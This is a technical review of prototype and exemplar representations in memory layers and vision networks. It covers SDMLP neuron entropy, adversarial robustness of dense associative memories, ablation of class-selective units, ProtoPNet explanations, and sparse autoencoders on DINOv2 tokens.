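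A layer that stores exemplars can be hard to tell apart from one that stores a prototype by behaviour, because it can respond most strongly to the average of its exemplars even though no neuron stores that average. For example, a layer might store two frog images, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and receive a new image halfway between them, $(0.71, 0.71)$. With $\beta = 18$, the two neurons' combined response to the new image is 1% of their combined response to a stored frog. With $\beta = 1$, it is 9% higher than their response to a stored frog.

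The theories make clearer predictions about the neurons themselves. For CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, their simplest versions predict:

| Representation | Neurons per class | Training images per neuron | Classes per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 1 | 5,000 | 1 |
| Stored exemplars | 5,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared features | No fixed number, since classes share neurons | Up to 50,000 | Several |

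An SDMLP with 1,000 neurons and $k = 10$ fits neither of the first two rows. The average neuron is active for 500 images, and if the neurons were divided evenly among the classes, each class would have 100 prototypes, each covering a subgroup such as one kind of frog. The average of 500 follows from the size of the layer and the choice of $k$, so it isn't evidence of what the network learned. Training determines which images activate a neuron, and in particular how many classes they come from.

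### How many classes activate a neuron

Bricken and colleagues measured this with class entropy, averaged over neurons and weighted by how often each neuron is active. They don't state the base of the logarithm, but it must be $e$, because they report an entropy of 2.25 for their ReLU network. Almost every image activates every neuron in that network, so its entropy should be close to the maximum for ten classes, which is 2.30 in base $e$ and 3.32 in base 2. The table converts each entropy $H$ into the effective number of classes, $e^H$.

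| Network | Entropy | Effective classes per active neuron | Accuracy after the last task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDMLP | 0.99 | 2.7 | 0.54 |
| SDMLP with masking | 1.36 | 3.9 | 0.35 |
| Top-K without the other SDM rules | 1.48 | 4.4 | 0.29 |
| SDMLP without unit-length weights | 1.96 | 7.1 | 0.20 |
| ReLU | 2.25 | 9.5 | 0.21 |

The SDMLP's neurons are the most specialised, but few can be specific to a single class. For a neuron with an entropy close to 0.99, 60% of the images that activate it might be frogs, 30% deer and 5% each from two other classes.

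These numbers almost certainly describe networks trained on embeddings, although Bricken and colleagues don't say so next to the table. The SDMLP's accuracy of 0.54 matches their embedding experiment with the same optimiser, SGD with momentum. An ordinary network trained on the pixels of all ten classes together reached only 0.53, and an SDMLP that learned the classes from pixels in stages would be unlikely to beat that. The entropy values and the pictures of animals therefore come from different networks, so we don't know the entropy of the neurons whose weights look like frogs and deer.

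The training schedule may also have lowered the SDMLP's entropy. Bricken and colleagues measured it after the network had learned five tasks in a row, each with two classes. A neuron that learned from only one task and responded equally to both of its classes would have an effective number of classes of 2, not far below 2.7. They think separate groups of neurons formed for different tasks, because some neurons were active much more often than others during training. An SDMLP trained on all ten classes together might have less specialised neurons.

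The embeddings already separate the classes well, so a neuron that responds to a small neighbourhood will tend to respond to few classes, whatever it has learned. All five networks presumably received the same embeddings, so this can't explain the differences between them, but testing an untrained Top-K layer would show how much of the specialisation exists without training.

Dead neurons probably explain part of the difference between the SDMLP and the plain Top-K network. With 55% of its neurons dead, the Top-K network has about 450 left, and each is active for an average of 1,100 images instead of 500. Neurons that are active for more images will usually be active for more classes.

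In the network without unit-length weights, Bricken and colleagues found 13 greedy neurons that responded to many classes, and they report that a few neurons were active for up to half of all images. If all 13 were that active, they would fill an average of 6.5 of the ten places per image. The entropy of 1.96 may therefore mostly reflect these 13 neurons, and the others could be much more specialised.

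### Specialisation and forgetting

Bricken and colleagues conclude that networks with more specialised neurons forget less. This is plausible because training on a new class changes only the few neurons that respond to it. Reducing $k$ from 10 to 1 in a layer of 1,000 neurons limits the changes further, and it raised final accuracy on embeddings from 0.63 to 0.70.

But the correlation is weak evidence for this explanation. It includes only five networks, and two of them forgot almost everything, so we can't tell from their accuracies which forgot more. The entropy values also come from the end of training, after the forgetting had happened. If a neuron learns frogs in one task and the next task pulls it towards ships, it may respond to both, which raises its entropy, and also vote less reliably for frogs. In that case overwriting causes both the high entropy and the low accuracy. Measuring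 entropy before each new task would show whether specialised neurons are less likely to be overwritten.

Class entropy isn't quite the right measure either, because forgetting depends on how tasks share neurons. A neuron that responds equally to frogs and deer has an entropy of 0.69, whether the network learns the two classes in the same task or in different ones. If it learns them in the same task, later tasks may not change the neuron. If it learns deer after frogs, training on deer changes a neuron the network uses to recognize frogs. Calculating entropy over the five tasks instead of the ten classes would account for this difference.

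Other networks also avoid forgetting without learned prototypes, so low forgetting is not a sign that a layer has learned recognisable ones. The FlyModel (Shen and colleagues, 2021), another relative of SDM based on the fruit fly brain, uses Top-K activation but never changes its address weights. In Bricken and colleagues' experiments with 10,000 neurons, the FlyModel reached 0.82 on embeddings and the SDMLP reached 0.71, although the FlyModel trained for only one epoch per task. EWC, which doesn't limit how many neurons learn, reached 0.65.

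### The grandmother neuron

Bricken and colleagues compare the neurons they trained on pixels to the hypothetical grandmother neuron, because each one seems to specialise in a class or even in particular images. The problem with this comparison is that it also implies that each neuron responds to its subject from new angles and to nothing else, and that recognition fails without it.

An SDMLP neuron is unlikely to meet either condition. In the networks whose entropy was measured, the average active neuron responds to the equivalent of 2.7 classes. With $k = 10$, up to ten neurons contribute to each decision, so losing one would rarely stop the network from recognising a frog.

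The SDMLP is closer to the findings of one study they cite than to a grandmother neuron. Quiroga and colleagues (2005) recorded neurons in the human brain that responded to many different pictures of the same person. They later described this as a sparse code, in which a small group of neurons responds to each person, and distinguished it from grandmother neurons. The SDMLP also activates a small group of neurons for each image, but these groups can't recognise the same object across very different pictures.

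### Images made to fool the network

If a network recognises a 4 by comparing it with whole digits, an image should have to look like another digit before the network changes its answer. Krotov and Hopfield (2017), in *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, tested this with four of their MNIST networks, which had steepness $n$ of 2, 3, 20 and 30. They used *adversarial images*, which are images deliberately changed to make a network misclassify them.

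One experiment started from random noise and repeatedly changed the pixels to make the network more confident that the image showed a particular digit. At $n = 2$ and $n = 3$, this produced speckle that people can't recognise, although the network classified it confidently. At $n = 20$ and $n = 30$, it produced plausible handwritten digits.

They also changed real test digits towards the network's second choice until the errors for the two classes were equal, which put each image exactly on the boundary between them. At small $n$, the boundary image looked like the original digit with a little speckle. At $n = 30$, it looked like two digits merged into one, or like the original with the other digit faintly visible.

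The formula for the class scores explains much of this. Before the tanh, the gradient of the score of class $\alpha$ with respect to the pixels of an image $v$ is

$$\sum_\mu \xi^\mu_\alpha\, F''(\xi^\mu \cdot v)\; \xi^\mu .$$

Every change the attack makes to the image is a weighted sum of the network's weight images. The slope $F''$ sets how much each one contributes, as it does in learning, so the attack mixes hundreds of features at $n = 2$ but draws mainly on the best-matching memories at $n = 30$. If these memories look like digits, the changes will too. The recognisable adversarial images confirm that the memories in the weight images determine the network's decisions, but they aren't independent evidence that the network has learned prototypes.

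Krotov and Hopfield then tested whether images made to be misclassified by one network are also misclassified by others. For each network, they changed all 10,000 test digits until each just crossed that network's decision boundary, so each network misclassified about 99% of its own images. The network with $n = 30$ correctly classified 97% of the images made at $n = 2$ or $n = 3$. Networks with smaller $n$ misclassified images made at $n = 30$, but Krotov and Hopfield argue that people would also misread many of these because they contain parts of both digits.

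They repeated the test with 1,000 images per network, generated from noise. The network with $n = 2$ was 98.5% confident about its own images, and the one with $n = 3$ was also very confident about them. The networks with $n = 20$ and $n = 30$ were about 10% confident, which is chance level for ten classes. All four networks confidently recognised the digits generated at $n = 30$.

The low confidence may come from the activation function rather than the prototypes. If an image has half the overlap needed for an activation of 1, its activation at $n = 30$ is $0.5^{29}$, about two billionths. Almost any image that doesn't closely match a memory therefore produces ten scores near zero. A useful control would be to train the memories at $n = 2$ and test them with the activation function for $n = 30$. If this network also rejected the speckle, that would show that rejecting it doesn't require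 recognisable weights.

### How robust the steep networks are

*Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* points out that steep networks resist images transferred from less steep ones, but that images made for a steep network still fool it. The tests therefore don't show that steep networks are hard to attack directly. Every classifier has boundaries between its classes, so the difficulty of an attack depends on how much an image has to change to cross one. Krotov and Hopfield show examples but don't report the size of the changes. A visible ghost of another digit could still be a numerically small change, because it spreads over many pixels.

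The transferred images were also a mild attack, because they were just past the boundary of the network they came from. An attacker could go further past it or target both networks together. Steep networks may also make gradients less useful to an attacker. Where all activations are close to zero, the gradients are too, so an attack can stall even if a small change in another direction would work. A network that resists one kind of gradient attack may therefore still be vulnerable to others.

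*Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey of the field, calls the claim that dense associative memories are more robust "not empirically supported". That is fair for robustness in general, because all the tests used MNIST and one way of making adversarial images, but too harsh for the transfer results, which are clear. The survey reports similarly limited robustness in radial basis function networks, whose neurons respond only to inputs near a stored centre. These networks resist some attacks and are less confident when fooled, but adversarial images can still fool them.

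Steepness doesn't fully explain the results either. When Krotov and Hopfield put the same steep activation functions into ordinary deep networks, the networks coped better than ReLU networks but worse than dense associative memories. They conclude that other parts of their training method matter too. Bricken and colleagues cite this work as part of their evidence that Top-K makes networks robust to attacks, but its networks had no Top-K rule, so it can't show that an SDMLP would be robust.

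Later theory deals with a different kind of attack. *Algorithmic Analysis of Dense Associative Memory* (2026) studies a memory that is trying to recall a stored pattern while an adversary flips some of its correct neurons in each of ten rounds. The predicted limit on the share of neurons the adversary can flip per round is

$$\rho^* = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\gamma - n(n-1)\,\alpha\big),$$

where $\gamma$ is the initial overlap with the pattern, on a scale up to 1, and $\alpha$ measures how full the memory is. For $n = 3$, $\gamma = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.005$, this is 28.5%. Such a memory can repair a lot of damage, but flipping neurons during recall is very different from making small changes to an image so that a classifier gives the wrong label. For the digit classifiers, the best evidence is still Krotov and Hopfield's own tests.

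### Removing selective neurons

A neuron can respond mainly to frogs without the network needing it to recognise them. We can test this by setting the neuron's activation to zero and measuring how much accuracy falls. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, did this in networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They measured how selective a unit is by

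$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activation for its preferred class and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 0.6 for frogs and 0.2 for everything else scores 0.5, while one that responds only to frogs scores 1. In convolutional networks, a unit is a whole feature map, which is the set of responses of one filter at every position in the image.

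Selective units were no more important than others. On MNIST, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage, although nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues warn that studying highly selective units, or the inputs that excite them most, may be misleading.

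They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can learn only by memorising. These networks lost accuracy faster than normal ones as more units were removed. A network that memorises individual exemplars therefore seems to depend more on each unit, even though a unit's preference for a class is a poor guide to its importance.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy doesn't show the damage to individual classes. When they removed a unit that responds to beds from a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls cut accuracy on waterfalls by 50%. A 23-point drop in one of 365 classes changes overall accuracy by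 only 0.06 points, so the two groups' results can both be right.

Selectivity predicted how badly a unit's removal would hurt the worst-affected class. The largest of 365 changes in class accuracy would look somewhat large even if the changes were random, but chance wouldn't explain why removing a unit selective for beds affects accuracy on bedrooms. Removing the five most important units for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28% on average, while removing random units made almost no difference. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found that some units matter for most classes, some only for particular ones and some not at all.

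Units that respond mainly to one category can have distinct roles even in a network trained without labels. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) trained a network to tell individual photographs apart, then found units that respond mainly to faces, bodies, scenes or written words. They removed one group at a time, and each removal impaired the network on different object classes. The average correlation between the patterns of impairment was only 0.02. Units can also prefer a category without any training. In one layer, 14.6% of units passed the selectivity test before training and 35.7% afterwards, but the untrained units' preferences didn't carry over to a new set of images.

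### Training without selective neurons

Removing a unit from a trained network shows only whether that network relies on it. Removal may have no effect if other units perform the same function, and a network trained without the unit might have learned another solution. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore added the average selectivity of all units to the loss to discourage or encourage selectivity during training.

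A network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, became more accurate when training discouraged selectivity. Average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22, and accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6%. On CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 did not lower accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only 2 percentage points. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested.

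A network could lower this penalty and still keep its selectivity by spreading it over combinations of units. One unit might carry the sum of a frog signal and a ship signal, and another their difference, so that neither unit is very selective but the next layer can easily recover both signals. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the most selective combinations. These also became less selective as the penalty increased, so the network hadn't simply moved its selectivity from single units to combinations. The effect was much weaker in the last two convolutional layers.

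Class-selective units may still matter early in training. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked selectivity in a 50-layer network as it trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch, then fell in every group of layers except the last. Suppressing it in the other layers from the start reduced final accuracy, but suppressing it from the second epoch onwards had little effect. They suggest that early selective units are shortcuts that later training makes mostly unnecessary.

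In the last group of layers, by contrast, removing the most selective units first did more damage throughout training than removing random ones. These layers are the closest comparison for a memory layer, whose only hidden layer connects directly to the class scores. Morcos and colleagues had found no relationship between selectivity and importance in later layers, but they removed units one at a time, which can miss the effect if several units do the same work.

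Selectivity may also have benefits that ordinary accuracy doesn't measure. Ranadive and colleagues describe a follow-up by Leavitt and Morcos in which networks with more selective units resisted adversarial attacks better but coped worse with natural disturbances. This fits the transfer results for steep associative memories, though a selective unit in a deep network needn't be a prototype.

### Removing neurons from a memory layer

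These experiments used ordinary deep networks. In a Top-K layer, removing a neuron also changes how much the remaining neurons contribute. In the earlier example with activations of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 and $k = 2$, the two best-matching neurons contribute 0.3 and 0.1. If we remove the best match, the third neuron enters the top two and the layer subtracts 0.2 instead of 0.6, so the contributions become 0.5 and 0.4. If all three neurons contribute to the frog score with equal positive weight, removing the best match more than doubles that score.

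An experimenter could instead remove the neuron after the competition, which leaves only the contribution of 0.1. This measures how much the neuron contributed to the original decision, while removing it before the competition measures whether the layer can reach the same decision without it. A prototype could be important by the first measure and dispensable by the second, because other frog prototypes in the layer match almost as well.

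To test whether an SDMLP needs its frog prototypes, we could use both methods to remove all neurons that contribute mainly to the frog output, and compare the drop in frog accuracy with the drop after removing the same number of random neurons that are active equally often. The activity should match because removing neurons that are active more often does more damage, whatever they represent. We could then repeat the test with only the neurons whose weight images people recognise as frogs. If removing these did no more damage than removing equally active frog neurons with unrecognisable weights, we would learn little from the resemblance about how the network recognises frogs.

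## Prototypes in deep vision models, where weights are no longer images

Bricken and colleagues trained the SDMLPs that classify photographs well on 256-entry embeddings from a frozen ConvMixer, not on pixels. Each neuron therefore has 256 address weights that don't form a picture, so people can't pick out a layer's frog neurons by eye.

Arranging these weights in a 16 by 16 square wouldn't produce a recognisable picture, because the order of the entries in an embedding is arbitrary. If we shuffled the entries and every neuron's weights in the same way, the picture would change completely but the predictions would stay the same. Shuffling an SDMLP's pixels and weights together wouldn't change its predictions either, but pixels have an original order that lets people recognise a frog.

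We can't easily turn the weights back into a photograph. A list of 256 numbers may not be the embedding of any image, whereas every list of 3,072 brightness values is an image, even if it only shows static. Very different photographs can also have nearly the same embedding.

### Interpreting weights through photographs

Neurons in deeper layers have to be studied indirectly, such as by looking at the photographs that activate them most or counting the classes of those photographs. These methods show which photographs a neuron responds to, but not which part or feature of them causes the response. If the top photographs all show frogs on wet leaves, the neuron may respond to the frogs, the leaves or the shine. In a layer that takes pixels as input, the weight image would at least show whether the large weights lie on the frog or around it.

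The result also depends on which photographs we search. Most of Bricken and colleagues' networks learned from ImageNet32 before CIFAR-10. A neuron that learned snakes from ImageNet32 could look like a frog neuron if we search only CIFAR-10, which contains no snakes. One solution is to train the memory layer only on the dataset we use to inspect it. Skipping ImageNet32 raised the SDMLP's accuracy after the five CIFAR-10 tasks from 0.71 to 0.77 with 10,000 neurons and $k = 10$, but lowered it from 0.70 to 0.56 with 1,000 neurons and $k = 1$.

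### Why neurons died when the embeddings kept changing

Bricken and colleagues also tried training SDMLP layers together with the ConvMixer, placing them at its end or between its other layers. Many neurons died, and the networks forgot earlier tasks.

They looked at this more closely in the joint training on CIFAR-10 described earlier, in which only networks with at least 250 active neurons matched a ReLU network. The networks performed equally well for the first 20 epochs, until Top-K had taken almost full effect. After that, networks with a smaller $k$ had lower accuracy and more neurons that no validation image activated. The number of dead neurons may be lower, since other images might activate some of these neurons.

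They attribute this to the embeddings changing during training. A neuron that has settled near a group of images stays near them if the embeddings are fixed, but if the ConvMixer is still learning, the embeddings of the whole group can move away. The neurons that win for these images follow them, while a neuron that no longer wins for any image stops learning and stays where it was.

The gradient probably makes this worse. By the chain rule that gave the update of the address weights, and with the subtracted term $I$ again held constant, the loss falls fastest if the embedding $x$ of an image changes by

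$$\Delta x \propto \sum_{i\ \text{active}} \alpha_i\, w_i .$$

The coefficient $\alpha_i$ is positive for neurons that vote for the correct class more strongly than for the average class. Training therefore changes the ConvMixer so that each embedding moves towards the neurons that already win for it and vote correctly, and those neurons also move towards the embedding. A neuron that loses does not move and attracts no images.

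A result from the frozen embeddings supports this explanation. Adam and RMSProp kill many neurons on CIFAR-10 pixels, but they killed none when the SDMLP learned from frozen ImageNet32 embeddings, so embeddings aren't generally harder to cover than pixels. However, competition in the joint runs began after only about 10 epochs, compared with about 100 on CIFAR-10 pixels, so the neurons also had less time to reach the data. Freezing the ConvMixer just before competition starts would separate the two causes. If neurons still died, the early start would be the more likely cause.

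### Replacing prototypes with pieces of photographs

A network can learn embeddings and prototypes together without this problem. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, which recognises a bird by comparing parts of it with parts of birds from the training set. The paper's main dataset, CUB-200-2011, has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species.

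A convolutional network turns each photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 embeddings, one for each region. A prototype $p_j$ is a vector of the same length as one of these embeddings. The network compares it with all 49 and keeps the best match:

$$g_j = \max_{z}\; \log \frac{\|z - p_j\|^2 + 1}{\|z - p_j\|^2 + \epsilon},$$

where $z$ runs over the 49 embeddings and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the score finite. In one example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.95 for a prototype of that species' head and 1.45 for the head of a Brewer's sparrow. If $\epsilon$ is negligible, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. Because the network searches the whole grid, a head can match wherever it appears, unlike in a template that covers the whole image.

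This is a memory layer whose prototypes are the address weights. Each class has ten prototypes, and each prototype starts training with a value weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class.

Training has three stages. In the first, the convolutional network and the prototypes learn together. Their loss combines the classification error with two other terms:

$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} + \lambda_1\,\text{Clst} + \lambda_2\,\text{Sep} .$$

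The cluster cost, Clst, is the squared distance between a photograph's regions and the prototypes of the correct class, measured for the closest pair and averaged over all photographs. The separation cost, Sep, is the negative of the same average for prototypes of the wrong classes. The loss therefore falls when every photograph has a region near a prototype of the bird's own species and no region near a prototype of another species.

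In the second stage, the algorithm replaces each prototype with the nearest embedding of a region from any training photograph of its class. In the third, it adjusts only the value weights. Chen and colleagues prove that the replacement can lower the correct class's score only by a limited amount if, among other conditions, each prototype is already close enough to its replacement.

After the second stage, every prototype is the exact embedding of one region in one photograph, so it is an exemplar of a part, and we can display it by showing that region. Even a badly trained ProtoPNet would display pieces of real photographs, so a sharp picture is not evidence of a good network. The picture is informative only when we compare it with the regions that the network scores as similar to the prototype.

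ProtoPNet has no Top-K rule, which probably explains why its prototypes survive joint training. Every prototype produces a score for every photograph, so it receives a gradient from each one and can follow the embeddings as they change.

### When the network and people disagree about similarity

A ProtoPNet explains its decision with pairs of patches that it scores as similar. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that people can understand these explanations only if the network's scores match how similar the patches look to people. They ran two experiments in which the scores did not match.

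In the first, they changed a photograph so that a prototype of a bird's head matched the bird's stomach better than its head. No pixel changed by more than 8/255 of the brightness range, a difference too small for people to see. In their examples, the network still recognised the species, so the attack changed only the explanation.

They then measured how often they could move a match from its original place to any other. They succeeded for 99.5% of 200 test photographs with the convolutional network ResNet-18, and for 93% with the deeper ResNet-34. For each photograph they tried the five best-matching prototypes and counted a success if they could move the match for at least one, so the rate for a single prototype may be lower.

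A neuron that takes pixels as input is much harder to mislead this way. If a photograph has a typical brightness of 0.5, changing every pixel by 8/255 alters the image vector by about 6% of its length, so the photograph's cosine similarity with any weight image changes by at most about 0.06. A deep network has no such small limit, because each layer can amplify the change.

In the second experiment, which needed no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves slight traces that people barely notice, and left those of the other 100 species unchanged. The ResNet-18 version was 80% accurate when the test photographs were compressed in the same way, but only 45% accurate when they were uncompressed. If its accuracy on the other 100 species was still about 80%, it correctly classified only about 9%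 of the test photographs of the species whose training photographs had been compressed.

The network had evidently learned to use the compression as a clue. Its explanation would still show a wing next to a similar wing, and a viewer would assume that the wing's shape or colour mattered. The photographs that most activate an SDMLP neuron can mislead a viewer in the same way.

Both problems have partial remedies. Training on attacked photographs reduced the success rate of the first attack to 34% for ResNet-18 and 27% for ResNet-34, but it also lowered accuracy from 76% to 56% for ResNet-18 and from 80% to 59% for ResNet-34. Randomly compressing half of the training photographs, whatever their species, made the second problem much smaller. The ResNet-18 version reached 75% accuracy on the compressed test set and 76% on the uncompressed one. But this second remedy requires researchers to know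 in advance which irrelevant clue the network might use.

*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) describes a model that relied on a clue people can see. The researchers added distracting patches to bird photographs and deliberately chose a ProtoPNet that had overfitted to them. Twenty-seven of its 1,509 prototypes clearly showed only a patch, and the researchers used these to test whether people could find and remove bad prototypes. Displaying prototypes as pieces of photographs works well for this purpose, but it wouldn't reveal traces of compression.

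*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) shows that a network scores two patches as similar and also examines why.

### Duplicate prototypes and incomplete explanations

Without competition, many prototypes can learn the same thing. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) argues that prototypes tend to gather on the single region that best separates the classes. Several studies added penalties to the loss to keep prototypes apart, but according to the paper, the classification error outweighs these penalties. It instead proposes a geometric constraint based on the Stiefel manifold, the set of all collections of perpendicular unit vectors.

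*Diverse by Design* (Lin, 2026) also builds the separation into the architecture. Each prototype has its own attention head, a component that selects which regions of the image to use. Lin trains the network to concentrate on the bird instead of the background. The network reaches 81.7% accuracy on CUB-200-2011, with scores of 0.60 for coverage and 0.43 for diversity. Lin developed both scores for this study, so they are better for comparing the networks in it than for judging how distinct the prototypes look to people.

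Explanations usually show only a few of the best-matching prototypes. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) retrained three kinds of network on CUB-200-2011 and counted how many prototypes scored more than a tenth of the highest score for each photograph, which was their threshold for calling a prototype active.

| Network | Accuracy | Prototypes in use | Active per photograph |
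|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70% | 2,000 | 1,348 |
| ProtoPool | 67% | 205 | 168 |
| PIP-Net | 74% | 858 | 68 |

ProtoPool lets classes share prototypes. PIP-Net has no separate prototype vectors. Instead, it treats each entry of a region's embedding as the score of one prototype and applies a softmax across the entries, so raising one score lowers the others.

ProtoPNet is less opaque than its 1,348 prototypes make it seem, because most of them have almost no effect on a given species' score. About 99.3% of its value weights are practically zero, leaving an average of 14 non-negligible weights per species. The sparrow's score is therefore fairly easy to explain. To explain why the sparrow beat the other 199 species, we would also need the prototypes behind their scores.

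Schlinge and colleagues also removed about 108 of the 2,000 prototypes because they responded to more than one class and may therefore show background. Accuracy fell from 70.2% to 69.1%. They take the drop as a sign that background prototypes matter for classification, but accuracy varied by about as much between training runs. The overlap with the background hardly changed, so the procedure may have removed the wrong prototypes. They also expected their training setup to perform worse than the original ones, and they gave PIP-Net a coarser grid than its designers had used.

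Other studies have asked people whether prototypes are consistent. *Tell me why* (2025) adds prototypes to large pretrained vision models. For each prototype, it sampled 50 random photographs from those where the prototype had contributed to the prediction. For one prototype, all 50 showed a bird's breast, and for another, 82% showed a human. A third prototype responded to text, such as a signature, which could be an unwanted clue. Because the photographs were chosen at random, these figures cover ordinary matches as well as the strongest ones.

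*Personalized Interpretability* (2025) lets users correct inconsistent prototypes. The system selects prototypes whose patches fall into very different groups. If a user confirms that the groups don't belong together, the system splits the prototype. The study tested this with 54 participants, 18 each for birds, cars and pets.

*ProDG* (2026) generates pictures of prototypes, and people rated how similar these looked to the input photograph on a scale from 1 to 5. A high rating shows that the picture resembles the photograph, but the network may still respond to different features than the viewer does, as in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments. The survey *This looks like what?* (2025) lists the lack of standardised evaluation among the field's open problems.

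### Prototypes for a frozen vision model

Most of these networks need class labels. In *DisParQ*, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) learn prototypes without them, using DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained only on unlabelled images. DINOv2 divides a photograph into small patches and computes an embedding, called a token, for each patch. Each token also contains information about the rest of the image.

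DisParQ freezes DINOv2 and learns a bank of 1,024 prototypes. At each location $u$, the prototypes compete according to their distance from the local embedding $z_u$:

$$A_{n,u} = \frac{e^{-\|z_u - w_n\|^2}}{\sum_m e^{-\|z_u - w_m\|^2}} .$$

The network averages $A_{n,u}$ over all locations, selects the 16 prototypes with the highest averages, and assigns each location to the closest of these 16. It then replaces each location with its prototype's second learned vector, $e_n$. In memory-layer terms, $w_n$ contains the address weights and $e_n$ the value weights. A small transformer takes these values as input and predicts DINOv2's summary of the whole photograph.

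DisParQ also measures how the wheel in this photograph differs from the wheel prototype and stores the difference as a code from a fixed list. The paper calls this code an attribute. Without attributes, each prototype would have only one value, and the network would treat all wheels as identical. In other methods, a new kind of wheel might need its own prototype.

DisParQ deals with unused prototypes by adjusting the scores within each batch of photographs so that the network uses all prototypes about equally often. This may be why it can train its prototypes together with a small module that combines features from different layers of DINOv2, even though the embeddings change as the module trains. In a second stage of training, both the module and the prototypes stay fixed.

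A simple classifier reaches 83.2% on ImageNet with DisParQ's output and 83.4% with DINOv2's. Sixteen prototypes and their attributes therefore preserve nearly all the information that this task needs. We could remove the attributes and measure accuracy again to find out how much of that information is in the prototypes. If accuracy fell sharply, a list of parts such as "wheel" and "window" would be a poor summary of what the classifier uses. The small transformer also makes the decision harder to trace than in ProtoPNet, where each prototype adds to the class scores directly.

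### Sparse autoencoders on vision models

A more common way to interpret models like DINOv2 is to train a sparse autoencoder on their tokens. It works like the k-sparse autoencoders trained on pixels, but reconstructs tokens instead of images. Its dictionary atoms are directions in embedding space, so researchers interpret them by looking at the image patches that activate them.

Several atoms can be active at the same location, for example one for wheels and another for shiny metal. Pardyl and colleagues object that such overlapping codes mix what a part is with how it looks. They tested this with a retrieval task, giving the system a part of one object, such as an animal's head, and having it find the same part in other photographs. DisParQ beat three kinds of sparse autoencoder on most measures. However, Pardyl and colleagues designed the task themselves, and it suits a method that assigns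 one concept to each location. They also kept only the 16 strongest atoms of two of the autoencoders, which weren't trained with that limit. The third, a Top-K autoencoder, was trained with it, so that comparison is fairer.

Another problem is that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same tokens can learn quite different atoms if they start from different random weights. Fel and colleagues (2025) try to fix this in *Archetypal SAE* by requiring every atom $d_j$ to be a weighted average of data points:

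$$d_j = \sum_i W_{ji}\, a_i, \qquad W_{ji} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i W_{ji} = 1 .$$

Here the $a_i$ are tokens from the dataset. The set of all such averages is the *convex hull* of the data, which is a line segment for two tokens and a triangle for three. Since a large dataset has too many tokens to use directly, Fel and colleagues first use k-means to reduce them to a set of representative points. In a relaxed version, an atom can lie slightly outside the hull.

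Stability is measured as the highest average cosine similarity that can be reached by pairing each atom of one dictionary with an atom of the other. Constrained dictionaries were considerably more similar across runs than ordinary ones, and the relaxed version reconstructed the tokens about as well as the best unconstrained autoencoders.

Some of this similarity could come from averaging alone. Suppose the tokens have unit length and any two have a cosine similarity of 0.3. The averages of two separate sets of 50 tokens would then have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Atoms that blend only a few tokens would show much less of this effect. Random averages of the same number of tokens would therefore be a useful baseline for any stability score.

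### The convex hull and the SDMLP's constraint

SDMLPs and Archetypal SAE both build weights from training data, but they constrain different ones. An SDMLP's address weights stay near the data, which limits the inputs that activate a neuron. Archetypal SAE constrains its atoms, the value weights that determine what a neuron adds to the reconstruction. Its encoder's address weights are unconstrained, so an atom can be a blend of frog tokens even if other inputs also activate its neuron.

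A point inside the hull also may not resemble any real token. The point halfway between a frog and a truck is inside the hull, for example, but there may be no real tokens there. An SDMLP neuron would rarely end up at that point, because it would have to rank among the ten best matches for both frogs and trucks. However, an SDMLP neuron's weights can leave the hull, because its updates can subtract images and rescaling the weights to unit length can also move them outside.

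The ban on subtraction limits what an atom can represent. Subtracting a token for a blue car from a token for a red car might leave a direction that represents the change from blue to red. An ordinary sparse autoencoder can learn that direction as an atom, but an archetypal one would have to use something like the average of many red things, which may also contain whatever else those things have in common.

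### Tokens as mixtures of archetypes

In *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), Fel and colleagues trained a dictionary of 32,000 atoms on DINOv2 and examined which ones different tasks use. For classification, some of the important atoms were active everywhere except on the object. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" concepts. Whole photographs would show that the same kind of object is always near the patches where such an atom is active. Someone who looked only at those patches would see grass and sky and might conclude that the atom represents the background.

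The paper also questions whether separate directions are the right description of a token. It proposes that a token is a sum of several mixtures, each from a different set of *archetypes*, or extreme examples:

$$x = \sum_h \sum_i \pi_{hi}\, a_{hi}, \qquad \pi_{hi} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i \pi_{hi} = 1 \ \text{for every } h .$$

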